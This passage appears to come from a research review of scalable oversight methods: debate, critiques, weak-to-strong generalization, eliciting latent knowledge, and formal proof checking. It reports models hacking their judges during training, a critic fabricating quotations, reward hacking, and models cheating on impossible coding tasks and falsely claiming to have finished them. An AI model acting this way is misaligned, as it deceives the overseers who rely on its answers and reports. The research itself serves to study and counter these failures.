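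Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule, particularly as the three successful ones involved the most capable models. The June update added three pairings on maths problems, and debate beat consultancy in two of them. The judge in one of those two was gpt-oss, which had gained nothing from debate on programming, so the result depends on the task as well as on the models. But gpt-oss did about as well on maths when it read only the proposed solution, with a macro-F1 of 0.750, compared with 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy. Debate beat consultancy there because the consultant's defence of its own answer had misled the judge.

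A reader of the update objected that macro-F1 could favour debate because it gives higher scores to judges who divide their verdicts more evenly, while single advisers push judges towards approval. Elasky and colleagues replied with plain accuracy figures. Debate raised accuracy by about 11 points in both logic pairings and 7.6 points in the successful programming pairing, but only 2.5 and 5.0 points in the successful maths pairings. The same reader thought the method was a form of assisted grading, not adversarial debate, because the critic was free to agree with the proposer. The researchers accepted that their version isn't adversarial and said they wanted to test both kinds under training.

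### How the gap in ability matters

Carro and colleagues did use opposing debaters, and their model judges gained less than their human ones. After debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but not significantly (p = 0.068). Most of their other tests with models showed no gain from debate comparable to the one in people. Panels of three to seven model judges did not significantly improve group accuracy either.

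The contrast with people is hard to interpret because the human judges started at 41.3% accuracy. If a judge is already right 85% of the time, a debate can correct only a few mistakes but can overturn many correct answers. These two models were also fairly close to the debaters in ability, so we can't conclude much from this result about a judge that knows almost nothing about the subject.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested a wider range of abilities. They had models of different strengths debate questions from several datasets and judge the debates. They rated the models' skill on the Elo scale used in chess, and used Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena as a measure of general ability. On TruthfulQA, a dataset that tests whether models give truthful answers, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning debates. This makes sense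 if a more capable liar also faces a more capable opponent. The trends were similar on two other datasets, including QuALITY, but on a fourth neither judges nor debaters improved much with general ability.

They then used the TruthfulQA trends to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 Elo points, at which the stronger side would be expected to win about ten matches out of eleven. They allowed for intermediate steps, in which a weak model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Even with the best number of steps, the estimated chance of success was 51.7%, compared with 50% for a judge that picks a side at random. If extra ability doesn't help debaters, the low figure probably reflects how little weak judges get from a debate more than how well strong models deceive them. However, the estimate is extrapolated from models that weren't trained to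 win debates.

Kenton and colleagues also varied the debaters' strength. When the judge couldn't see the article, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, as Khan and colleagues had found. On text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, its accuracy varied much less between debaters, perhaps because it could work out much of the answer itself.

### Training debaters to win

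Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, so it matters what debaters learn when a judge's verdict is their reward. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate hard QuALITY questions. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was much more capable but couldn't see the story, so the experiment represents an overseer who lacks information but not ability.

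Before training, the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, agreed with a single consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. Arnesen and colleagues corrected this by training the judge on verdicts people had given in earlier experiments. They then trained the debater, which wrote two speeches for the same side at each of its turns. The researchers continued the debate from each speech and trained the debater to prefer the one that left the judge more confident in the debater's side.

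By the end of training, the debater won 67% of its debates against versions from other stages, up from 31%, and the judge's accuracy had risen by 4 percentage points. A consultant trained in a similar way convinced the judge 50% of the time, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

With training, the debater's speeches included 96% more quoted words, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself. The researchers then tried a second judge, GPT-4o, that had played no part in the training. Debaters that did well with the first judge also did well with the second (a correlation of 0.98), but this was much less true of consultants (0.51). The consultants seem to have learned partly what persuades one particular judge.

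Arnesen and colleagues also separated some of the ways in which debate might help. These figures are averages over the stages of training.

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant's case | 68% |
| A case for each answer, scored separately and then compared | 72% |
| Both cases together, written without sight of each other | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the nine-point advantage came from hearing both sides. Letting the debaters answer each other added at most two points, and rebuttals also contributed very little for Elasky and colleagues' judges. Because the researchers told each debater which answer to defend, the experiment can't show whether debate training would teach a model to choose the correct answer.

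### Judge hacking during training

Two experiments from 2026 let the model choose its own answer. In one, Wells and colleagues trained a proposer and a critic on maths problems, with a weaker model as judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a paper on the other experiment, reports that the proposer's solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

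A model can improve even as its judge gets worse. Suppose that, before the critic learns to exploit the judge, the judge approves 90% of correct solutions and 50% of wrong ones. Afterwards, it approves 40% and 10%. If half the solutions are correct, the judge's accuracy falls from 70% to 65%, and it now rejects most correct solutions. But it is still much more likely to approve a correct solution than a wrong one, so training still rewards the proposer for solving the problem. Such a judge can be useful in training even if it is almost useless for deciding which solutions to accept.

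The other experiment, at Google DeepMind, studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which works like RLHF but takes its reward from a model's judgement. The researchers tested whether debate would limit reward hacking, where a model earns more reward without getting better at the intended task. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved about two-thirds of the problems on its own. It stayed the same throughout training, and the model being trained soon overtook it.

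The trained model played both Alice, who solved the problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. The judge then voted eight times on whether her final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. In the baseline, Alice had no critic. For comparison, the researchers also trained a model directly on the answer key.

| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
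|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which the researchers consider more important. Without a critic, accuracy rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Developers without an answer key wouldn't see the fall, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

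The baseline model began to use crude tricks, and by the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained fake comments from the judge or Bob. It also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but she didn't start impersonating the judge or Bob.

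The two-point difference in peak accuracy is less certain than the difference after the peak. The researchers' statistical test treated several attempts at the same problem as independent, which they acknowledge makes it overconfident. Debate training was also slower, because they cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep it stable and used about half of each batch to train Bob instead of Alice. Slower learning may explain some of the delay in reward hacking.

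### Keeping the critic in check

The DeepMind experiment needed a word limit to work. In early runs without one, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but it also left Bob less room to explain a subtle mistake. The researchers think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. On this point, their findings are closer to those of Wells and colleagues than the paper's title suggests.

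Telling the critic to be honest did not help. One prompt made Bob an "Honest Broker" who should confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but by the end he rarely conceded anything and behaved just like a Bob told to find the strongest evidence against Alice. Some of his objections were to steps that Alice really had skipped, and others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. Elasky and colleagues' untrained critics had mostly made the opposite mistake of approving wrong answers.

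Even when the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, training with the reward soon taught her to ignore the instruction, and her accuracy peaked at a similar level to before. They call this a mild test because a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct than one merely following a prompt.

Alice's rebuttals made no difference with the normal judge, but they helped when the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning first and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. Bob then made up quotations and used capital letters for emphasis, and he easily swayed the judge. Allowing Alice a rebuttal made the weakened judge more reliable and raised her accuracy almost to the level she reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. Elasky and colleagues' critics had not learned to bluff, which may be why rebuttals did not help their judges.

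It is less clear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training in 2026 by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write many solutions and critiques, then selecting the ones a weaker judge favoured. On programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding an ordinary critic prevented this, and selecting the critic's most effective objections made no further measurable difference. Yet in preliminary runs at DeepMind, critics that didn't learn alongside Alice were no better than no critic.

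Arcadia Alignment used only 28 questions in its main analysis, and choosing the best of ten or twenty attempts applies much less optimization pressure than a long training run. A fixed critic may be good enough until the proposer learns what the critic overlooks. The group suggests that training the critic may matter only once the proposer has begun to exploit the debate.

Even a critic that knows the correct answer may struggle to convince the judge. In a separate test, the DeepMind researchers used the answer key to train Bob alone. He learned to say whether a solution was correct reasonably well when they rewarded him for that, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for persuading the judge to reach the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that its verdicts were too hard to change.

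## Can a strong model learn the truth from flawed labels?

Debate, critiques and cross-examination try to improve the overseer's judgement. Weak-to-strong generalization leaves that judgement as it is and relies on the strong model to become more accurate than the labels it is trained on. This could work because the strong model may already have the knowledge it needs. For example, a model trained on a lot of chemistry text can perhaps tell right answers from wrong ones before it sees any labels. Mostly correct labels may be enough to show it the task, and it can then use its own knowledge on the questions the overseer got wrong. But the labels also contain the overseer's mistakes, and the model could learn to repeat them.

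### An overseer, a student and a ceiling

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this question by using small models in place of human supervisors. They trained three models for each task.

1. The weak overseer is a small model trained on correct labels. It then labels new examples and gets some of them wrong.
2. The strong student is a much larger model trained only on the overseer's labels.
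3. The strong ceiling is the same large model trained on correct labels, which shows how well it could do with perfect supervision.

They scored the student by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − overseer) / (ceiling − overseer),

where each term is that model's accuracy. If the overseer gets 60% right, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points, so its PGR is 50%. A student that is no better than its overseer has a PGR of zero, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

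The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the computing power used to pretrain them varied by a factor of about ten million. They were given three kinds of task. The language tasks came from 22 datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and science, all turned into two-way choices. In the chess puzzles, the model had to find the best move, and in reward modelling, it had to predict which of two ChatGPT answers a person had preferred.

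| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Most helpful change |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 20% even with very weak overseers, often above 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss: from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest overseer and largest student |
| Chess | Near zero with the smallest overseers, above 40% for some closely matched pairs | Passing the labels through models of intermediate size |
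| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the answers: 10 to 20 points more |

Students beat their overseers in almost every pairing, although they were trained only to match the overseers' labels. In chess, however, larger students recovered less of the gap than smaller ones with the same overseer. Burns and colleagues therefore had the smallest model label puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labelled puzzles for the next. This helped in chess but made little difference to the language tasks and none to reward modelling.

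Reward modelling, the task closest to RLHF, had the weakest results. Its only answer key was people's preferences. The ceiling model learned from those preferences, so a student with a PGR of 100% would have matched the raters, including any liking they had for polished answers. Burns and colleagues measured the reward models' accuracy but did not train an assistant against one, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a reward model would remain reliable once another model started to exploit its mistakes.

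The confidence loss, which worked so well on the language tasks, lets the student partly trust itself. It changes the training target for each question to

(1 − α) × the overseer's label + α × the student's own verdict,

where the verdict is rounded to 0 or 1, and α sets how much it counts. For the largest students, α rose from zero to 0.75 over the first fifth of training, so they learned the task from the labels before relying on their own views. Suppose the overseer gives an answer an 80% chance of being correct, but the student thinks it is wrong. When α is 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2, and training strengthens the student's disagreement. If the student agrees with the overseer, the target is 0.95.

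The confidence loss helps only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with the overseer. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) tested it with GPT-2 as the overseer and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student. On science questions, the loss raised PGR from 46% to 61%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it lowered PGR from 4% to −11%, which means the student was less accurate than GPT-2.

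### Which mistakes does the student correct?

PGR is an average over all the questions, so it can hide an important difference between kinds of questions. Suppose an overseer labels 100 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and gets 40 wrong. On 20 questions the wrong answer is more polished, and the overseer always picks it. On the other 80 the answers read equally well, and the overseer makes 20 mistakes at random.

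A student can learn to correct the random mistakes on those 80 questions, because three-quarters of the labels are right and the pattern they share points towards the right answers. On the 20 questions with a polished wrong answer, every label is wrong, so more labels of the same kind would only repeat the mistake.

| What the student learns | Correct answers | Agreement with the labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
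| To copy every label | 60 | 100 | 0% |
| To pick the right answer unless the wrong one is more polished | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| To pick the right answer every time | 100 | 60 | 100% |

The student that scores 80 has recovered half of the gap overall, but none of it on the 20 questions where convincing answers misled the overseer. Its false positive rate on those questions is still 100%. A student that corrected those 20 errors but repeated the random ones would also have a PGR of 50%, and would be much safer to use as a judge.

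Training on the labels may also favour the less accurate student. On new questions, a student that has learned the overseer's preference for polish will agree with 80 of every 100 labels, while one that always picks the right answer will agree with only 60. Neither can match every label, because some of the overseer's mistakes are random and can't be predicted. If the student learns the truth anyway, the cause must be something other than agreement with the labels, such as the knowledge it started with or a decision to stop training early.

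### Reporting the truth or predicting a person's belief

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described a more general version of this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. In their example, a model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and people use it to find actions that lead to a future that looks good. But some of those actions would tamper with the cameras, which would then show happy people whatever was really going on. The model may need to represent the tampering to predict the picture correctly, but it is difficult to get the model to report it.

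In one example, people watch videos and say whether a diamond is safe. Developers use their answers to train a "reporter", the part of the system that answers questions. One possible reporter, the direct translator, puts into words what the model itself represents about the diamond. Another, the human simulator, predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. If the people labelled only simple cases and got them all right, the two reporters do equally well in training. But if a thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing a picture of it, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator says that the diamond is safe.

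If the training data includes even a few videos that fooled the people who labelled them, the human simulator fits the data better than a model that answers truthfully, just as the student that picks polished answers fits the invented overseer's labels better. Careful labelling can remove that advantage, but the simulator and the truthful model then fit equally well, and training might produce either one.

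One proposal for ruling out the human simulator was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with what the model represents internally, since the simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample, in which the reporter uses the model's internal state as a source of random numbers. If a person watching the video would think there was a 10% chance that the diamond was gone, the reporter can say "gone" in an arbitrary tenth of cases. Its answers vary, but they still contain no information about the diamond beyond what the person could see. Where simulating a person is simpler than translating the model's knowledge, this trick is also simpler than translating it.

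Something similar may already happen in language models. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Yang and colleagues in which strong models satisfied a weak supervisor on requests it understood but remained misaligned on those it didn't. An overseer who checked only requests the supervisor understood would have missed the misalignment.

### How much do students copy?

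In one of several tests for imitation, Burns and colleagues counted how often the student agreed with its overseer. With ordinary training, the agreement rate was often noticeably higher than the overseer's accuracy. If an overseer is right on 60% of questions and the student agrees with it on 70%, both must give the same wrong answer on at least 10%. The confidence loss reduced agreement, mainly on questions the overseer had got wrong.

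Copying also increased during training. When the student was much larger than its overseer, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell, even before it had seen every example once. Stopping at the best point would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and 5 in reward modelling, but finding that point requires the correct labels.

A larger set of flawed labels can be worse than a smaller one. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved this for a simple form of linear regression in which the student and overseer have the same abilities. With too few labels the student learns too little, and with too many it inherits the overseer's noise, so it does better than the overseer only in between. They cite Busbridge and colleagues (2025), who saw the same pattern in language models. But in Zeinalpour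 and Najafi's second model, where the student can be larger than the overseer, extra labels help when the student's size is what limits how much it can copy.

More encouragingly, Burns and colleagues found to their surprise that larger students copied fewer of the overseer's mistakes than smaller students did, even though larger students have more capacity to memorise those mistakes. A small model's mistakes may be hard for a large model to predict because they follow no pattern it recognises.

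To test this explanation, the researchers created sets of labels with the same number of mistakes but in different patterns. When the mistakes were random, the student's accuracy often kept improving throughout training. When all the mistakes were on the longest questions, the student learned them much faster than it learned a small model's mistakes. Length is a surface feature, like polish, so this second case is the closest the experiment came to an overseer who favors fluent answers.

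The most extreme test made the overseer's mistakes trivial to copy by adding a sentence to each question that gave the overseer's opinion on whether the answer was correct and asked for the student's. Average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. The student still had the same knowledge, but it now had an easier way to match the labels.

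Burns and colleagues warn that people's mistakes may be much easier for future models to copy than a small model's mistakes were for the students in this experiment. Language models learn to predict what people think and say by training on an enormous amount of human writing, but these students had not been trained to predict small models. The main results may therefore be too optimistic about human overseers, especially about mistakes that many people share.

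They also caution that the students had probably seen questions much like these, with good answers, during pretraining, whereas a model that knows more than any person may have knowledge that nobody has written down. In a small test of this, they used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to label pictures for a newer vision model that had learned from images without labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time and the student 64.2%, with a ceiling of 74.9%, which is a PGR of 41.5%. So a student can also use knowledge that it has never seen put into words, at least for recognising objects.

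### When a student can't fit the mistakes

Whether a student copies its overseer's mistakes may depend on how easily it can reproduce them. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) proved in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student corrects its overseer when it can't fit the overseer's mistakes without making extra mistakes elsewhere.

The argument relies on neighbours, examples that the student tends to treat alike, such as a sentence and its paraphrases. Suppose the overseer has mislabelled one review but correctly labelled five others that say almost the same thing. A student that gives all six the same label has to disagree with the overseer either once or five times. Training favours disagreeing once, so the student corrects the mistake.

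The theorem applies separately to each group of cases with the same correct label. Let α be the overseer's error rate in the group, d the share of cases where the student disagrees with the overseer, and c a measure of how widely the correctly labelled cases connect to the mislabelled ones. If c is 0.8, for example, half of the correctly labelled cases will have neighbours among at least 40% of the mislabelled ones. For a student that always treats neighbours alike, and under some further technical conditions,

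student's error rate ≤ d + α × (1 − 1.5c).

If α and d are both 20% and c is 0.8, the student's error rate is at most 16%, so the student must be more accurate than the overseer. If c is only 0.5, the limit rises to 25%, and the theorem no longer guarantees an improvement.

An experiment with film reviews tested this. The overseer was a crude rule that called a review positive if it contained the word "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a simple classifier that worked from another model's numerical summary of each review. On negative reviews, where c was about 0.85, the rule was wrong 11% of the time and the student was wrong 4% of the time in the worst of five runs. On positive reviews, where c was about 0.5, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the student 35%. As the theory predicted, the student corrected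 the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but not on positive ones.

The student's design mattered too. A classifier that only counts words could learn to look for "incredible" and "horrible" and ignore everything else. It would then reproduce the rule exactly, including its mistakes.

The theory suggests a way to make it harder for a student to copy an overseer's preference for polish. An overseer with this bias might approve a polished wrong answer and reject a clumsy version that makes the same claim. A student that treated the two alike would have to disagree with one of those labels. If the overseer had also rejected several other plain versions, the student would fit the labels best by rejecting them all. Developers could try this by adding reworded answers to the data and training the student to give every version the same verdict. Without that training, the student could fit both labels,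 because a language model can easily tell polished writing from clumsy writing. The method fails if the overseer finds the error convincing however it is worded.

### Unfamiliar cases

Students also depend on the overseer having learned from cases like the ones it now labels. Cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so an image classifier can learn to recognise the background instead of the animal. This spurious correlation usually gives the right answer, but it can lead the classifier to mistake a cow in a desert for a camel, much as fluency can lead a reader to accept a well-written error.

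Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analysed what the student learns from such an overseer. In their model, the student's gain over the overseer depends on the share of unusual cases, such as cows in deserts, in the examples the overseer learned from and in the examples it labels for the student. If the two shares are equal, the student always becomes more accurate than its overseer, given enough labels. If they differ, the student may not surpass the overseer even with unlimited labels, and its gain tends to shrink as the difference grows. Experiments on several image datasets supported the theory.

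A similar mismatch could arise when training language models. People learned to trust fluent writing when fluent errors were fairly rare, and RLHF that rewards polish makes such errors more common. The comparison is loose, because the overseer in Liu and colleagues' theory is a regression model that learned from a limited number of correct labels. But it suggests that an overseer whose labels were good enough for one version of a model may give worse labels for the next, even if the overseer hasn't changed.

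Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that a student can end up less accurate than its overseer when the overseer labels unfamiliar data. Their overseer learned from ordinary photographs, then labelled photographs that had been damaged in 19 different ways. The student did worse than the overseer on 11 of the 19. They compare the overseer to a radiologist who is used to one scanner and misreads images from another. An overseer of a model that knows more than any person would probably often be in the same position, because the model's most valuable answers would be about things people haven't seen before.

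### Choosing which labels to trust

If an overseer's labels vary in quality, developers can try to keep only the good ones. Liu and colleagues trained a student in the usual way, then retrained it on the cases where it was most confident. This consistently improved its accuracy when the shares of unusual cases differed widely. But confidence is a poor way to detect mistakes that the student has learned thoroughly. A student that had learned the preference for polished answers might be most confident about the answers it gets wrong.

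In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from the overseer's internal activity whether its answer was right, using general-knowledge questions with known answers. They then used the network to choose which of the overseer's labels to keep on other sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, the overseer had 1 billion parameters and the student had 13 billion. The overseer was right 43.1% of the time.

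| Training of the student | Accuracy | Share of the possible gain from training | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 0% | 81% |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% | 12% | 83% |
| Weak labels the network trusted | 80.9% | 96% | 99% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% | 100% | 100% |

The researchers measured progress from the untrained student's accuracy. The last column instead applies Burns and colleagues' formula to the same figures. By that formula, even the untrained student has a PGR of 81%, because it was already much more accurate than its overseer. A high PGR can therefore mean that the student learned a lot from the weak labels, or only that the labels did little harm. Burns and colleagues noticed the same problem in chess, where some students with very weak overseers did worse than a similar model that hadn't been trained on the weak labels.

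By either measure, the trusted labels were almost as good as correct ones. Still, the method needs correct labels for similar tasks, and it became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. It also relies on the overseer's internal activity, which developers can't read when the overseer is a person. They would have to predict a person's mistakes from outward signs, such as how long the person took and how polished the answer was. That might work well for a known bias if someone had measured it on questions with an answer key.

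Lang, Huang and Li train the student on other questions with known answers to estimate the chance that it knows an answer. When the estimate is above 80%, the student learns from its own answer instead of the overseer's label. With GPT-2 as the overseer, PGR rose from 46% to 65% on science questions, from 4% to 15% on BoolQ, and from 21% to 35% on a set about everyday situations. The method reduces the influence of the overseer's biases, but also the overseer's control, because the student supervises itself on questions where it uses its own answer.

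Another option is to use several weak models as overseers. Jeon and colleagues' method, RAVEN, trains the student first on examples where all the overseers agree, then lets the student learn how much weight to give each one. In most cases, the student gave the most weight to the best overseer without being told which it was. But overseers that share a bias will agree on the same wrong answers, and the student will be trained on those answers from the start.

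Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that the most accurate overseer isn't always the best teacher. They divide an overseer's average squared error into a part that the student inherits and a part that it filters out because it can't represent it. The student's own error is

A + the inherited part,

where A is the error it would make even with correct labels. In one of their examples, the overseers have an average squared error of 5 in two different situations. The student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether it can represent the overseers' largest mistakes. A person who is often wrong in ways that the model can't reproduce could be a better teacher than one who is seldom wrong but always falls for polish.

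Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data can't always show which overseers to prefer. They construct two situations that look identical without correct labels but require opposite choices. Comparing overseers reveals how their errors differ, but not the error they share, which can change which of them the student should learn from. For example, if all the overseers favour polished answers, their disagreements won't reveal that bias. A limited number of correct labels can settle the choice, and the number needed depends on how many comparisons between overseers are still unresolved, not on the student's complexity. These results cover linear students, such as a simple classifier on top of a fixed model, and may not hold when fine-tuning a whole language model.

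### Better labels from debates and critiques

Weak-to-strong training and debate can work together, and Burns and colleagues describe them as complementary. Debate improves the labels, and weak-to-strong training improves what the student learns from them. In the invented example, a debate that exposed half of the 20 polished errors would raise the overseer's score from 60 to 70. A student that then corrected the 20 random errors would score 90, compared with 80 without the debate. But if debaters found a reliable way to fool the judge, the debate would add systematic errors to the labels, and the student could learn those too.

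The Google DeepMind experiment on debate training is one attempt at the combination, although it used a judge's votes as a reward rather than as labels. The model's accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic but eventually fell without one, as the accuracy of Burns and colleagues' student models did.

Jin and colleagues use the weak model as a critic instead of a labeller. The strong model answers a question, the weak model comments on the answer, and the strong model tries again. A critic can point out a missing condition without being able to produce the right answer. A 14-billion-parameter model with a critic about a quarter of its size improved from 61.6% to 72.1% accuracy on a test of following instructions, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on difficult science questions.

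Some of this gain may come from having a second try. Without a critic, at least one of the model's 16 attempts succeeded on 77.8% of the instruction tasks. The researchers also tested the worst critiques they could find, where possible choosing ones that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, and this success rate was still 88.0%. But on the science questions, those critiques removed the entire gain.

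They then trained the strong model to give the improved answers without a critic. At this stage they kept a critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer matched an answer key. The method therefore relies on correct labels at the point where a misleading critique could do the most harm.

### Labels from people

None of the weak-to-strong experiments described here trained a strong model on flawed labels from people and then checked it against an independent answer key. Nearly all used smaller models as overseers, and the film-review experiment used a rule. Burns and colleagues had human judgements for reward modelling but treated them as the correct answers. The evidence that strong models correct their overseers' mistakes therefore comes mostly from mistakes that people may not make and that large models seem to have difficulty copying.

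Wen and colleagues came closer to using human labels by training one of their reward models on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY stories. Training a model against that reward model made its errors more convincing and barely improved its accuracy. But the model usually lacked the part of the story it needed, so this wasn't a fair test of whether a model that can answer correctly would still learn its overseer's mistakes.

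Burns and colleagues suggested checking their results by having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest models. QuALITY may offer an easier test, because its creators collected answers from people who had only 45 seconds per question. Researchers could give a model the full stories, train it on those hurried answers and score it against the answer key. They would need to report PGR separately for questions where most readers chose the same wrong answer, since the model could do well on the rest just by averaging out the readers' guesses.

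## What happens when there is no answer key?

In the experiments so far, researchers had an answer key, so they could count the wrong answers that overseers approved. Someone who asks an AI model for a new result has no key. An automatic check can replace the key for some kinds of work, most clearly mathematical proof.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, a formula closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread out. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2. *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker* (Linford, 2026) reported that a draft of the proof in ordinary prose ran past 250,000 pages. Reading it at ten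 pages an hour would take about 12 years of full-time work.

Nobody needs to read the proof to know that the hypothesis is true. Alpöge released it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Mathematicians ran the check within hours, and the proof passed. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

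People still have to confirm that the theorem in Lean states the Riemann hypothesis, with the right definition of the zeta function and no extra assumptions. But the statement and its definitions are much shorter than the proof, so experts can check them carefully. Polished writing doesn't affect whether Lean's checker accepts a proof, so a model trained to pass it would have to find a valid proof or a bug in the software.

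A computer can only check claims that someone has stated precisely, though. Researchers might prove that an AI system never lies, given certain assumptions about how it works. They would still have to judge whether those assumptions were true of the real system, which Lean can't help with.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, call a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with proving a theorem. Fuzzy tasks have no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them. Some are still easy to judge. Most people can tell whether a picture shows a bus, even if they couldn't write down a rule for it. The paper is about fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge, which often include deciding what a piece of research implies.

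Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, including Geoffrey Irving, examine a plan in which AI agents do the research needed to make their successors safe. Each generation helps produce an overall safety assessment of the next, an estimate of the probability that the new agent isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If the estimate looks good enough, developers deploy the new agent, which then helps assess its own successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents don't sabotage the research, but argue that the plan could still produce a confident assessment that is badly wrong.

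Developers can't safely test whether a new agent would do serious harm by giving it the chance. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, measurements of the agent's internal activity and experiments on weaker models, then decide how much they can infer from it about the new agent.

Scientists often make poor judgements when they have no answer key, and correct them later. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. Their mistake did little damage in the meantime, but a mistake in a safety assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous agent before anyone noticed the error.

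### Errors that survive review

Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to spot than errors in human research, partly because training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. This could mislead people if, for example, reviewers found 90% of coding slips but only 20% of mistakes about what a result means.

| Research by | Coding slips | Mistakes about meaning | Errors reviewers find | Errors reviewers miss |
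|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90 | 10 | 83 | 17 |
| AI agents | 20 | 20 | 22 | 18 |

The agents make 60% fewer errors, but slightly more of them get past the reviewers. The reviewers see only the errors they find, so they would probably conclude that the agents' work was much more reliable.

Agents may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't. An agent testing whether another model is scheming might name a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to that model. A reviewer may not think to check for this. Because models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, the same information could leak in ways that a person would never notice. Future agents may base their conclusions on concepts that people can't follow, and may produce so much research that reviewers have to rush.

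Some evidence supports the first of these claims. Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved more wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF, although those questions had an answer key. Bowkis and colleagues also cite developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished such tasks 29% of the time. But the testers knew that the tasks were impossible, so they could easily recognise a false report. These figures show that models misreport their work, but they don't measure how often reviewers miss it. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, and they have no direct comparison of the errors left in human and AI research after expert review.

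### When findings share a flaw

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is right. The standard rule for updating on evidence is

new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if the agent is safe / probability if it is scheming).

Suppose developers think an agent is equally likely to be safe or scheming, and they give it ten honesty tests. A safe agent always passes, while a scheming agent has a 50% chance of passing each test. If a scheming agent's results are independent, each pass doubles the odds that the agent is safe. Ten passes multiply those odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, leaving about a 0.1% chance that the agent is scheming.

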